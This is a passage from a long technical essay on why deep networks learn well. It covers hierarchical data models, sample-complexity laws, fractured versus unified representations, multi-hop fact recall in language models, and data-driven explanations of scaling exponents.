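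x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + ... + x_1x_2x_3...x_10

With 30 inputs in total, a five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, but the same network with the same settings learned nothing useful when trained on the product alone.

Both functions are compositionally sparse, so sparsity can't account for the difference, which depends on whether partial progress lowers the loss. If a network has found nine of the ten relevant inputs, their product is uncorrelated with the product of all ten, so the gradient doesn't indicate that the network is close. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs from 30. In the staircase, x_1 is correlated with the target by itself. Once the network has x_1, it needs only one more input to reach x_1x_2, and each later term also adds one input. Testing the candidates for each step in turn would take at most 30 + 29 + ... + 21 = 255 tests. In measurements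 during training, the network learned the terms in this order.

Abbe and colleagues also proved a general result about sums of products in which every product of two or more inputs contains another product in the sum with exactly one fewer input. If the coefficients are neither too large nor too small, a network can learn such a function in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and the range of the coefficients. The proof uses an unusual network with squared units, trained one neuron at a time, so it supports the experiment but does not describe standard practice.

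The product of ten inputs is hard only for some learners. An algorithm that treats each example as an equation can usually identify the ten inputs from about 40 examples, if none of the labels are wrong. Unlike gradient descent, it doesn't need the lower steps. This is a specific, testable form of match, because we can name the structure in the data, a learner that depends on it and one that doesn't.

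Learning also becomes much easier if the examples show the intermediate steps of a calculation. Danhofer and colleagues point out that a learner could then master each part separately. A gate with two inputs can compute only 16 functions. If those inputs could come from any of a thousand earlier values, there are about 500,000 possible pairs and 8 million combinations of pair and function, which a computer can check one by one. Even the cryptographic function would become learnable, since its intermediate values would reveal the key. In a related result, Eran Malach proved in 2023 that for any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset from which even a very simple next-word predictor can learn it.

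Written language contains many worked steps, in proofs, recipes, explanations and programs. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why chain of thought helps, where a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step is a simpler function than the jump from question to answer. They also cite an analysis by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before it produced "Austin", so it can also take some steps without writing them down.

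This reply is persuasive for text, but it attributes success to a fact about the training data instead of a property of everything computable. In that data, people have already divided hard problems into manageable steps. But they leave out steps they find obvious, and Danhofer and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how many steps a learner needs to see.

Photographs usually come with a label but no worked steps, so something in the images and labels has to reveal the useful intermediate features, as the shorter products do in a staircase. This is hard to check on real photographs because nobody knows their true hierarchy. Partly for that reason, Cagnetta and colleagues created the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial datasets whose hierarchy the experimenter chooses.

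## What trained networks learn from hierarchical data

The theorems about depth show that a deep network can represent a hierarchical function compactly, but not that gradient descent will find such a solution. Researchers can use the Random Hierarchy Model to test whether it does, by counting the examples a network needs and looking inside the network for the parts they put into the data.

### A hierarchy with known rules

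The model is a small grammar that generates inputs from the top down. It starts with one of n_c classes, which play the role of labels such as "cat". Each class can expand into any of m different strings of s high-level features. Each of those features can expand into any of m strings of s lower-level features, and so on through L levels. The final string has s^L symbols, and the learner receives only that string and its class.

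Strings that expand the same feature are synonyms. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) gives an example in which the feature α can expand into aab or aba, and a can expand into 000 or 101. Replacing 000 with 101 therefore leaves everything higher up unchanged. No two features can expand into the same string, so every valid string has only one possible parent. The experimenters draw the rules at random within this limit and then keep them fixed.

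Suppose that s = 2, L = 3 and m = n_c = 8, and that every level has eight symbols. A class expands into two symbols, then four, then eight. There are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, strings of eight symbols, and with these settings each belongs to exactly one class. Yet three tables define the whole task. Each table gives the parent of each of the 64 possible pairs at one level.

The task lacks two properties that often make learning easier. The inputs fill the whole space of possible strings, so their intrinsic dimension isn't low. The function also isn't smooth, because changing one symbol can change the class. A network that learns the task from few examples must be using some other property of the task.

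### How many examples deep networks need

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy. They recorded how many examples it took to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number followed a simple law:

examples needed ≈ n_c × m^L

For the case above, this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Adding a fourth level would multiply the examples needed by eight, to 32,768, and raise the number of possible inputs to about 2.8 × 10^14. With these settings, the number of examples needed grows as the cube of the input's length, so the networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. Fully connected networks gave similar results if they had more than L layers.

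Cagnetta and colleagues tested networks with a single hidden layer at L = 2 and found that the number of examples they needed was a fixed share of all possible inputs. This held even for a much easier target, an error of 70% of the guessing rate. At L = 3, a fixed share of the 16.8 million possible inputs would be far more than 4,096 examples, but they did not test shallow networks there.

The deep networks needed fewer examples than shallow ones, but more than an ideal learner would. The three tables have 192 entries in total, each specifying one of eight parents, so writing them down takes at most 576 bits. Each label provides up to three bits, so a learner with unlimited computing time could probably find the rules from a few hundred examples. Gradient descent needs more examples because of the way it finds the rules.

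### How a network finds synonyms

Because the rules are random, some classes produce a given pair of symbols more often than others. Synonyms are distributed across the classes in the same way, because the class can influence a pair only through its parent, which synonyms share. A learner can therefore count how often each pair occurs with each class and group the pairs whose distributions match. Replacing each pair with a symbol for its group shortens the input from eight symbols to four, and repeating this step leads to the class.

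The profiles become visible only with enough examples. Getting from a class to the first pair of symbols takes three choices among eight options, which makes 512 routes. They lead to 64 possible pairs, so each pair gets about eight routes, with a typical deviation of √8, or 35%. This deviation is the signal that distinguishes one group of synonyms from another. In a training set of P examples, a given pair occurs with a given class about P/512 times, and chance alone makes this count vary by about √(P/512). This noise falls to 35% of the count when P/512 reaches eight, which requires 4,096 examples. The general calculation gives n_c × m^L, the same number the experiments found.

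Cagnetta and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, one step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to such counts. They also tested full networks by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. With too few training examples, the representation was sensitive to the swaps. With about the predicted number, the layers mirrored the hierarchy in the data: swapping the lowest-level synonyms barely changed the second layer's activity, swapping those one level up barely changed the third layer's, and so on.

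Networks that don't learn features fail on this task. In lazy training, which occurs with certain settings, a wide network can fit its training data while its weights barely move from their random starting values. The network combines the features it started with and can't build new ones that treat synonyms alike. Such networks suffered from the curse of dimensionality even when their architecture matched the hierarchy exactly.

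Deep networks also fail when the lower levels of the hierarchy don't correlate with the label. Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every low-level string equally common in every class. The target was as hierarchical as before, but the networks stayed close to the guessing rate even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The product of ten inputs that gradient descent failed to learn in the staircase experiments is hard for the same reason. So a hierarchy in the data is not enough, even for a deep network. The match can be stated precisely as one between a hierarchy whose lower levels correlate with the label and a deep network that can learn features, and removing either one causes failure.

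The law rested at first on experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly m^L examples in a feasible number of steps. Their argument requires that the label correlate with the low-level parts, and that this signal be strong enough to identify useful features without leading the lower layers to overfit. The proof applies to a network trained one layer at a time, whose designer already knows how many symbols belong together, so it doesn't cover standard training. It also doesn't prove the other half of the original conjecture, that shallow networks must fail.

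### From fixed trees to language and images

Real sentences have trees of different shapes. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each rule produce either two or three symbols. With three levels, a sentence has between 8 and 27 symbols, and the learner must work out which ones belong together. Some strings have more than one reading, much as "the complex houses" can be a noun phrase or a subject with its verb. Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that infers the rules from correlations between the label and short runs of symbols. They used it to predict that the number of training examples needed would grow as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary. Convolutional networks and transformers both behaved as predicted.

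Language models predict the next symbol instead of a class. Greenspan and colleagues explain that a model trained on limited data can detect only fairly short-range correlations, which limits its effective context window. With more data, the model can use more distant symbols, and its loss falls as a power of the amount of data.

Predicting symbols is an inefficient way to discover a hierarchy. Korchinski and colleagues compared it with latent prediction, in which a network predicts its own representations of hidden parts of the input. The table shows how these two methods and learning from labels scale, ignoring constants and logarithms. It assumes eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight rules per symbol. It uses groups of three symbols rather than two because, with groups of two, every string would be equally likely and a network could learn nothing about the rules from the symbols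 alone.

| Levels | Learning from class labels | Predicting symbols | Predicting own representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 262,144 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 2,097,152 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |

Each unknown rule on the path between a group of symbols and the prediction target weakens their correlation and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. The path from a high-level feature down to a visible symbol gets longer with each level, but if the network has already recovered one level and predicts features at that level, the path always contains three rules. Predicting features in this way recovers everything except the class labels.

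A plain clustering algorithm with no neural network achieves the same scaling. This is some evidence for a general principle, because it suggests that grouping equivalent parts level by level would help any learner facing such data. It also shows that a good result doesn't require a deep network. Leading language models train on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child encounters, and Korchinski and colleagues suggest that one reason is the amount of data needed to predict symbols.

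All these results concern artificial grammars. Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared the law with results on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the law gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and assuming four levels would raise the upper figure to about 500,000.

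Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, allow a better test. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) studied what happens when a model removes noise that has been added to a picture. If the data are hierarchical, the picture's class should change abruptly once the noise passes a threshold, while some low-level features survive as parts of the new picture. Favero found this transition in both images and text. The result supports the idea that natural data are hierarchical, but it doesn't show what the rules of the hierarchy are.

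### Learning a hierarchy without reusing parts

A network can learn a hierarchy without reusable parts. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the same table of pairs applies at every position in the string. A convolutional network has to use the same filter everywhere, but a fully connected network could learn a separate copy of the table for each position. We couldn't tell from the sample complexity whether it had done so. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated for their simplified network that sharing weights across positions doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

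Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked for reuse directly by comparing two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting the activity of each internal unit in the same way shows how the network builds up the skull.

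One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 candidates. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind the chosen pictures and occasionally added units or connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. The retrained network's picture looks identical to the original.

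The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most units show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing any weight in the trained network just distorts the picture.

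Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, such as the two sides of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent can't change independently. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in the largest models.

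Kumar and colleagues find hints that language models can use separate procedures for what should be a single skill. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but every time it gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It apparently had no single procedure for adding that worked for all objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that a better model might have unified its procedures, or might just have more separate ones that cover more cases. That is a fair point, but it means that correct answers can never count against their hypothesis and only tests inside the network can.

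### How far the skull generalizes

The skull comparison shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internal organization, but it is much weaker evidence about deep learning in general. The detailed comparisons cover only three pictures, all generated by small networks. Picbreeder's users also influenced the outcome, since they liked symmetrical pictures and pictures that produced interesting offspring. The evolved skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they resembled a skull. When earlier researchers ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a fixed target picture instead of human choices, it produced bloated networks, so the skull network's organization seems to come more from the open-ended search than from evolution.

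The trained network also had little to gain from reuse, because its training data included every pixel of the picture and it never had to generalize. A network that learns the left side of a face and must predict the right side needs the symmetry, but this one could learn each side separately and do just as well. Kumar and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether training on many skulls would lead a network to unify them.

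*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference between the two networks causally, distinguishing representations that are equivalent on observed data from those that also respond in the same way to interventions. The skull networks are equivalent only in the first sense, so the difference between them should matter once someone changes them.

In Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, two members of the original team tested one such change. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network learns something new and loses what it knew before. Their simplest example is the function |x|, which a hand-built network can compute as

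k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1

Suppose someone retrains this network on positive x only, lowering the slope to 0.25 and then raising it back to 1. If training mainly adjusts k, the slope for negative x falls and recovers along with the slope for positive x. If the network handles the two sides separately, the negative side can drift. After 20 such cycles, the hand-built networks had forgotten significantly less than the trained ones, as long as the slope changed in small enough steps.

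The skull gave the same result. Lehman and Stanley retrained both networks on the area around the mouth, alternately opening and closing it. Over 30 cycles, the evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face deteriorated. Most of the new targets were made by changing a weight in the evolved network, which gave that network an advantage, but it also did better with some targets made in an image-editing program. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted across one side, every network forgot a lot. So unified parts help when the change fits the way they divide up the task.

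### Whether gradient descent can find unified parts

Other experiments show that gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured representations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, by an independent group, measured how many of a network's weights can be altered slightly while its picture still looks like a skull, butterfly or apple. The researchers used a model that interprets images to check this. The evolved networks scored 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57 on the three pictures. Trained networks scored zero after weights were removed by standard methods, but up to 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24 when the researchers instead repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and trained the rest further. The measure is crude because it also counts weights that do nothing, but the results suggest that a network's wiring strongly influences which solution training finds.

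*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss instead. It trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and penalizes the first for activity that is hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, networks that drew the Picbreeder butterfly developed more symmetrical internal patterns. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Such a transformer typically fits its training examples quickly but answers new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. With a standard penalty on large weights, one run fitted the training set in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalize. Adding the new penalty cut the typical number of steps needed to generalize by a factor of about 12.

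In the run without the new penalty, the network's internal patterns gradually became highly regular as it approached generalization, so conventional gradient descent can find a regular solution on its own. Unlike the skull, this task requires the network to answer questions it hasn't seen. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) similarly reports that fully trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, kept two hidden variables apart, while networks with only their input and output connections trained ended up mixing them. As with the lazy networks, the result depended on whether the network learned features.

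### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Language models offer evidence of reusable intermediate steps at a much larger scale. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas, then Austin. A model could do the same, or it could use a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from units called features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features influenced one another and the answer. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin".

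The researchers tested this path by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, identified from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

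The swap is good evidence of a reusable part, because the same later step produced the right capital for a state that the sentence had not mentioned. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step path, so the model had more than one mechanism for the same fact. The swap also took a stronger intervention when the replacement was not a US state, which suggests that the part works better for some inputs than others. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that such steps exist but not how common they are.

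Models seem to work through longer chains of facts in a less orderly way. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require up to four facts, using a method that turns a model's internal activity into text. If the model worked through the facts in order, the intermediate answers should become readable in earlier layers than the final one. They found no exception to this order when questions required two facts. But on four-fact questions, in Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion weights, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues think the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely answers, and later layers select among them. A model may not use the information that can be read from its layers, but their interventions support a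 role for this early recall.

Llama 3 often failed to combine facts that it could recall separately. Among questions for which it recalled every fact correctly, it got 59% of those combining two facts right, but only 41% of those combining three or four. If it had a dependable procedure for chaining facts, recalling each one should have been enough to answer the combined question.

### Tests of new combinations

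Compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, is the most direct test of whether a network can reuse those parts. It is hard to test in real language models because nobody can be sure which combinations appeared in their training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts of the form "Anna's teacher is Boris" and "Boris's home is Cairo". They tested whether it could name the home of Anna's teacher.

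The network learned all the individual facts. It also trained on questions that combined two facts, but these questions used only some of the facts. It eventually answered new questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-fact questions. Later in training, it also improved on questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own. But if the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

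The cause was where the network stored the facts. When a question requires one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. When a question requires two, the lower layers find Boris, and the upper layers then have to look up his home. They can do this only if training has given them their own copy of that fact, because they can't use one stored only in the lower layers. This is a fractured representation in Kumar and colleagues' sense, since the network needs two separate mechanisms for one piece of knowledge.

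The researchers then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the input through the network twice. The second pass could now use the same stored facts as the first, and the network generalized to every kind of question, even though the data had not changed. The network reused the facts because the new architecture required it, just as a convolutional network reuses its filters because its designers built it that way.

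A larger experiment suggests that training on ordinary language doesn't easily remove this limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last requires a birth year that takes two steps to find. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion word fragments, did not reliably beat guessing among the three years. Their slight advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 word fragments of background text. These models had to answer immediately, whereas if a model can write down the intermediate person first, each step becomes a question about one fact.

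This fits the Dallas example. Text about American states gives a model many chances to use "the capital of Texas is Austin" as the second step of a longer inference, whereas the facts in the birth-year test are new each time. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger than the models in these tests and may manage more steps internally, but the results with invented facts suggest that a larger model can still store two separate copies of the same fact.

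### Whether success shows reusable parts

Good performance alone doesn't show that a network has reusable parts. The trained skull network matches the evolved one at every pixel but lacks such parts. The number of training examples a network needs is more informative. A network that learns the Random Hierarchy Model from 4,096 of 16.8 million inputs can't be relying on a list of them, and Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that it has learned which strings are interchangeable. So success with few examples is evidence of hierarchical features, at least on tasks with this structure. It is still not evidence of reuse, because every training string contains examples of the rules at every position, which gives the network enough data to learn a separate copy of the rules for each position.

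To detect reuse, an experiment has to teach a rule in one place and test it in another. The two-fact questions do this, and the standard transformer passed only when the training data had already shown the fact in the second place. Swapping Texas for California, however, shows that large models contain some parts that accept different inputs. These results suggest that gradient descent finds a hierarchy when correlations in the data reveal it, but unifies parts less reliably, mainly when the architecture or the task nearly requires it. If reuse is a principle of intelligence, current networks follow it only partly, and much of their success doesn't depend on it.

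Success in mathematics doesn't change this conclusion, even though proofs often reuse earlier results. A model that writes out its reasoning can cite a lemma wherever it needs one, as formal proofs in Lean cite results from Mathlib. The lemma is then in the text, where the model can consult it again, so the weights need not contain a single unified version of it.

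## Explanations that lie in the statistics of the data

Deep networks trained on the artificial grammars learned the hierarchy only when correlations in the data revealed it. Some researchers therefore try to predict what a network will learn, and how fast, by measuring its data. Several of these predictions have been precise, and they are the strongest argument for calling deep learning's success a fact about the data.

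### Natural images and edge filters

The best-known measurement of photographs is the power spectrum, which shows how much of an image's variation is broad shading and how much is fine detail. In 1987 the psychologist David Field found that the power in natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency. Doubling the frequency cuts the power of each component to about a quarter, but a two-dimensional image has four times as many components in each octave as in the octave below. Every octave therefore holds about the same total power, as one would expect if scenes are statistically alike at any magnification.

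The spectrum helps predict which frequencies a network's first layer favours, as in Chowers and Weiss's formula. It can't predict edge detectors, because it depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels. Shifting the waves that make up a photograph by random amounts leaves the spectrum unchanged but turns the picture into something like a cloud.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field derived edge filters from a further property of photographs, sparsity. They described each small patch as a sum of patterns φ_i with strengths a_i, and searched for the patterns that minimized

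cost = Σ (patch − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ S(a_i)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second is a penalty, such as the absolute value of a_i, that is smaller when the sum uses a few patterns strongly than when it uses many weakly. After training on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes, most of the patterns were small groups of stripes at particular angles, much like the Gabor filters in trained networks and the preferred stimuli of cells in the visual cortex. A single edge-shaped pattern can describe most of an outline crossing a patch, even though the outline affects dozens of pixels.

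Olshausen and Field also ran the same program on artificial images. It learned dots from images of scattered dots and gratings from images of gratings, so the edges came from the photographs. The program had one layer and no labels, so edge filters are not evidence for the value of depth or for any skill at recognizing objects. But the penalty is part of the program, and without it edges would do no better than any other set of patterns that could reproduce the patches.

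Photographs are also local, in that nearby pixels depend on each other much more than distant ones. Favero calculated how much this helps by studying extremely wide convolutional networks, which are simple enough to analyse. If the target function is local, these networks can adapt to its spatial scale and escape the curse of dimensionality. If all we know about a function is that its slope is limited, halving the error takes roughly 2^d times as many examples, where d is the number of variables. That is 512 times as many for a function of a nine-pixel patch, and more than 10^308 times as many for a function of a whole 32-by-32 greyscale image. But recognizing a dog takes more than adding up separate judgements about patches, so locality can be only part of the explanation.

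### Intrinsic dimension and scaling laws

Low intrinsic dimension leads to a prediction about how networks improve with size. For many networks, the loss follows a scaling law, falling as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers measure by training networks of different sizes. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derive α from the intrinsic dimension of the data in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*.

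Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length one, and a model with N parameters cuts it into about N smaller cubes with sides of length s. Then N = s^(−d). ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, so suppose the model fits one flat piece in each small cube. Its deviation from a smooth target is then proportional to s², and the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Replacing s with N^(−1/d) gives

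error ∝ N^(−4/d)

For d = 20, increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, a cut of 37%. The cut is 84% for d = 5 and 17% for d = 50. The formula also explains why scaling laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. In 20 dimensions, halving the sides of the small cubes takes 2^20, or about a million, times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The value of 4/α closely matched the dimension they measured. They also built a teacher that added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. These data have nine dimensions, but a student can learn the two functions in separate parts of the network, so only the six-input function should limit its progress. The measured α fit six dimensions rather than nine. Simple image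 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also matched the formula.

Language fits the theory much less well. The exponent then accepted for GPT models was 0.076, which makes 4/α about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in GPT-2. The theory allows this, because 4/d is only a minimum for α and a target with special structure can be easier to learn. But later work has widened the gap. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however good the model is. Fitting a curve without accounting for this loss can underestimate α by almost a factor of two. For Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, they obtained an α of about 0.35, which makes 4/α only about 12.

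The constant 4 is also uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α, which halves every estimate, and treats the results as orders of magnitude. It notes alongside its table of published curves that insufficient training makes the dimension look larger than it is. Particle physics offers a cleaner test because the number of independent variables is known in advance. Networks there learn to approximate the formulas that give the probabilities of collisions, and *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that the exponent predicted from the number of variables holds as a lower bound.

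### Whose dimension it is

For real images, the value of d depends on where it is measured. Pope and colleagues measured it in the pixels and got between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10. Sharma and Kaplan measured it in the last hidden layer of trained networks, and they cite a figure of about 8 for a strong CIFAR-10 classifier. The error of such classifiers falls with an exponent of about 0.5, which matches 4/d when d is 8. The pixel figures would give exponents between 0.15 and 0.31. The comparison is rough because the networks in these studies differ, but it suggests that the formula works best when d is measured after a trained network has discarded variation that doesn't matter for the task. Sharma and Kaplan accept that the dimension depends on the task and perhaps on the network.

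It isn't clear that real data have a single intrinsic dimension. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that the estimates assume a smooth surface of fixed dimension, and that a finite set of separate images can't provide direct evidence of one. In GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension of about 7 among the words of a single passage, but at least 90 across passages. Pope and colleagues also compared pairs of classes from four collections of real images. Pairs with higher dimension were mostly harder to learn, as with their artificial images, but some of the learning curves crossed when there were few examples, and they concluded that other features of the data matter too.

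Even at the measured dimensions, learning would require enormous training sets. Low dimension should also help simpler learners as much as deep networks. Favero gives the example of isotropic kernel methods, which label a new image by a vote of the training images, weighted only by their distance from it. With fewer dimensions, the nearest training images are closer and the vote is more reliable, yet these methods often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks.

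### Word frequencies and learning from context

By Zipf's law, the r-th most common word in a text occurs about 1/r as often as the most common one, so a few words are very common and many are rare. Rare words are also bursty. "Otter" may appear thirty times in one article and not at all in the next thousand.

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues linked both properties to in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a character to classify. A model could do this by storing every character's label in its weights, or by finding a similar character in the sequence and using its label. To find out which method a model used, they tested it on new characters with newly assigned labels, which it could get only from the sequence, and on familiar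 characters missing from the sequence, which it could classify only from its weights.

Models trained on bursty sequences, in which the character to classify had already appeared several times, learned to use the context, while those trained on evenly mixed sequences relied on what they had stored in their weights. Training on more classes also made models use the context more. When all classes were equally common, models that were better at one were usually worse at the other, but a skewed distribution close to Zipf's law let a model do both, storing the common characters and looking up the rare ones. This supports the data side, because in-context learning had looked like a sign of general intelligence in large models, yet small models developed it when their training data had ordinary statistical properties of text.

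The same experiments show that the statistics weren't enough. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks of similar size on the same bursty sequences, but these never learned to use the context. Gautam Reddy reproduced the main effects in 2024 in a network with two attention layers, and traced the ability to a mechanism that finds an earlier match for the current item and copies the label after it. Attention makes this search easy, while a recurrent network must store the whole sequence in a fixed amount of memory. Training time also matters, since Aaditya Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning could appear and then fade as training continued on the same data.

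### Deriving scaling exponents from text

A popular explanation of scaling laws also relies on skewed frequencies. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and a model learns skills in order of frequency. After it has learned n skills, the frequencies of the rest add up to something roughly proportional to n^(−0.5), so the loss also falls as a power law. For years, nobody could get a numerical prediction from this kind of argument for a real language model and text collection.

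*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) did so with two different measurements. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens (words or word fragments) weakens with the distance n between them. The paper found that it falls as n^(−β). The second is how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the preceding context gets longer. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of preceding tokens taken into account.

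The derivation is short. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of a size around 1/√P. A model can detect a real correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the useful context extends to about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. The uncertainty left at that distance gives the loss:

loss above the minimum ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should extend the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the removable loss by 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025, and the same increase in text should cut the removable loss by 28%. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on varying amounts of each dataset. Without adjusting anything to make the curves fit, they found that the losses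 fell at about the predicted rates.

The derivation does assume that once a correlation becomes detectable, the model quickly learns to use all the text within that distance, so that the limited context remains the bottleneck. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for their transformers. They expect it to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of word sequences, which would face the curse of dimensionality as the context grew. They also had to estimate γ with trained models, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. The tests extend to only a few tens of tokens, while leading models take in more than 100,000.

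In a 2026 study, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks, sequences that move from point to point in a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. They checked that the walks contained no power laws, yet the loss still followed one. Even a program that only counts how often each step occurs has an excess loss that falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't show that the data contained one, though its exponent may still depend on the data. When they moved from text that preserved only the frequencies of neighbouring pairs towards text more like real language, the exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to about 0.5, while the exponent for the amount of data hardly changed.

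Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and attribute the exponents to the learner. A language model's last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, the scores must keep growing to bring its probability closer to 1, and the gradient shrinks as they do. Liu and Gore argue that this makes the loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time, and that the statistics of the text affect only the constant factor. In their account, training on ten times as much text, read once, cuts the removable loss by 54%. The published exponents for Chinchilla are 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later reanalysis, on either side of the predicted one third.

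Liu and Gore suggest that each account is right for a different stage of training, with exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 early and one third later. The experiments also differ in how they vary the amount of text. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model on each amount and made sure that text was the only limit. Large models usually see each passage about once, so more text also means more training steps, and a curve can't separate the two effects. The claim that language statistics set the exponent is well supported for small models with limited text, but it remains open for the largest ones until someone varies text and training steps independently at large scale.

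### Circles of months and the night sky

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shape of some representations from word counts. Inside language models, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, those of historical years lie along a curve, and a simple linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its representation. Word counts are a plainer explanation for these patterns than the idea that the models have worked out how time and space are organized.

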